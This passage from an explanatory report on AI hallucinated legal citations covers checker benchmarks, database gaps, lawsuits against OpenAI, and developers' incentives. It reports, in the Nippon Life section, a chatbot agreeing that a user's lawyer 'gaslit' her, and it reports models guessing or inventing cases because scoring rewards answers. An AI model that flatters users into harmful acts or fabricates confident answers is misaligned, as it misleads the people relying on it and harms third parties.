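4. Open the opinion, search for the quoted words and check the page number.
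5. Read the relevant part to see whether the court held what the brief claims.

The researchers tested it on 390 excerpts, most of them from real briefs in which they had planted errors. They created misquotations by replacing one or two words with synonyms, and misrepresentations by changing the meaning of the stated holding.

They scored the results with three measures. Recall is the share of the false passages that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 combines the two, and a low value of either one pulls it down:

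F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With search tools, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%. That gives 2 × 0.408 × 0.844 / (0.408 + 0.844), an F1 of 55.0%. Without the tools it found only 58.2% of the false passages. Liu and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Opus 4.8, which made the opposite trade:

| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | False passages missed, per 100 | False alarms over the same text |
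|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% | 37 | 20 |

Claude Code has the better F1, but a lawyer about to sign a brief might still prefer GPT-5. F1 gives equal weight to missed fakes and false alarms, while a missed fake can cost the lawyer thousands of dollars and a false alarm takes a few minutes to check. But GPT-5 would issue about 207 warnings for every 100 false passages, and checking them at three minutes each would take more than ten hours. A judge's clerk who screens every filing may prefer the checker that raises fewer false alarms, especially since a false alarm could lead a judge to accuse an honest lawyer.

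False alarms are an even bigger problem where fakes are rare. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark involved an error. Suppose a checker finds 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine citations. If 250 of 1,000 citations are fake, it flags 210 fakes and 75 genuine citations, so most warnings are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are fake, it flags about eight fakes and 99 genuine citations. About 12 out of 13 warnings are then wrong, and a busy reader may start to ignore them all.

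### Closed databases

Part of the trouble is that the checker can't search every American court opinion. The opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service has them all. The federal courts' own system charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Weaker models often flag a genuine citation as fake because CourtListener, a free collection, lacks the case. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with 65.9% of the genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a far higher share than GPT-5 did.

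Wrong page numbers are the hardest errors to catch, because the numbers come from commercial publishers' printed editions and free copies often omit them. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. CourtListener also has no information on whether a later court has overruled a decision, so a checker that relies on it can approve a case that is no longer good law.

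LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have this information and could probably build better checkers than outsiders can. But they sell mainly to lawyers, so people who represent themselves, who file most of the known fakes, would still have to rely on the free collections.

Better access would not fix everything. GPT-5 ran out of its 30 allowed steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The excerpts typically contained two citations, but the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000.

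A cheaper safeguard is to ask a second model and accept an answer only if both agree, leaving a person to review the questions on which they disagree. In the multiple-choice experiment by Demir, this halved the number of wrong holdings that the best chatbot-style model chose. The second model was a type that returns a probability for each option, and one model of this type was as accurate as the best chatbot at one fifty-fifth of the cost. OpenAI also sells a model of this type, but on its own it chose a wrong holding in 60.8% of the passages for which no option was right, about twice as often as Jev, the most cautious model of the type.

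### Suits against developers

Developers would have a more direct reason to act if the people harmed could sue them. In the first notable attempt, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely described him to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge reasoned that a reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the statement as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he had suffered no damage.

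The ruling in *Walters v. OpenAI* gives companies a reason to warn users even if users ignore the warning, because it can help defeat a claim. The ruling is a weaker guide to claims over invented precedents, because Schwartz did believe ChatGPT, and an opponent with a bill for 219 hours of legal work can prove damage.

In a case closer to this subject, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Nippon had settled a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer reminded her that she could not reopen it. She gave his letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. According to Nippon, the chatbot agreed, and she fired him and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits (Kalish 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement,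 abusing the legal process and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*).

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that Nippon should direct its complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). OpenAI is in effect blaming users for relying too much on ChatGPT. The company also called ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but said it predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Kalish thinks these two descriptions of ChatGPT conflict.

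Nippon replied that it was suing the company, not the chatbot, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. This seems the stronger argument, because a maker can be liable for a defective product even if the product has no intent. But Nippon did not plead a product defect. It also sued under an old Illinois law aimed at unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 law that bars corporations from practicing law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. The case was still pending in October 2026.

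Even a win for Nippon might do little to reduce invented citations. Nippon's account includes only one, and most of its costs came from answering a stream of motions in a dispute it had already settled. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about product design, and that the underlying failure "was not a hallucination problem". A chatbot that cited only real cases could have encouraged Dela Torre just as much.

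Claims about advertising may be easier to win. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000. The company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. *LLM let you down?*, by the law firm CMS, lists exaggerated marketing and sales talk that plays down known limits as possible grounds for suing software vendors. If Webb's account is accurate, his sales representative's promise might qualify. New York legislators have considered a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue.

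### Why the companies changed

Few of the documents that describe these changes give court cases as a reason. The clearest exceptions come from people selling checkers. BriefGlance's *Legal Tech Fights Back Against AI’s Courtroom ‘Hallucinations’* promotes one called RealityCheck by citing Charlotin's count and Heather Hersh's $2,500 fine. Kalai and Vempala also mentioned the *Mata* penalty on the first page of their 2023 theoretical proof, and Kalai later wrote the 2025 paper on guessing with colleagues at OpenAI. This connects a court case to a developer's research, but the mention is weak evidence that the penalty prompted the work, and even weaker evidence that it changed ChatGPT.

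The other documents point to general causes. OpenAI described WebGPT before any lawyer had used ChatGPT, and it published its warning about overreliance in March 2023, before Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. Artificial Analysis gave two reasons for its test, the general need for reliable facts and the way ordinary scoring rewards guesses. Axios described AI companies' years of work on getting their systems to answer from documents, and did not mention courts.

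The pattern of results also suggests that the court cases were not a main cause. Google and OpenAI had seen the same headlines about lawyers, yet Argon guessed 4% of the time and Astra 59%, so most of that difference must come from the companies' own choices. GPT-5.1 also invented cases about five times as often as an earlier free model, which should not have happened if OpenAI had been trying hard to stop invented cases in particular. It would cost a developer very little to test each new model with the 92 prompts that Liu and colleagues used.

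Competition explains more, because a developer can rise in a prominent ranking by reducing guesses. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the firm's overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. The incentive is not very strong, however, since GPT-6.2 Astra placed second on the same index while guessing more often than not.

The court cases probably put more pressure on legal vendors. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name specific products in court, and no vendor wants a judge to quote its advertising beside a list of fake cases. The test published by Magesh and colleagues is another possible cause, since vLex changed its page at about the same time. The edited pages give no reason for the changes, and both pressures may well have contributed.

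### Fines on users and demand from customers

A $5,000 fine on a lawyer costs the developer nothing. It may help the developer, because each sanction supports the view that the user was to blame. A typical court decision also doesn't identify a product that needs fixing. eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the entries in Charlotin's database name the tool. A more cautious model also annoys users who wanted an answer. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who also runs the technology side of an AI company, told Axios that developers optimize for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and finished tasks, none of which is the same as truth.

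The usual reply is that customers demand reliability, and there is good evidence that they do. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations and OpenAI advertised a 2% hallucination rate, which neither would have done if buyers did not care. Harvey worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks in which a single important hallucination means no credit.

But customers can reward only the reliability they can see. Per 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Claude Fable 5.1. A user notices each time a model declines to answer, but not each time it is wrong. If she notices fewer than about half of the wrong answers, and minds each one as much as a missing answer, she will think Carbon, the more cautious model, is worse. Buyers of legal software who saw only the advertisements in 2023 also had difficulty judging reliability.

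Public tests can correct this. Daniel Ho, who worked on the study with Magesh, told Lerner that law firms should use their purchasing power to make vendors publish benchmark results. A large firm can insist on seeing results before it signs a contract, though by March 2026 it had 806 vendors to choose from. A person who uses a free chatbot for her only lawsuit has no contract to withhold, and she may not learn that the product failed until the judge tells her.
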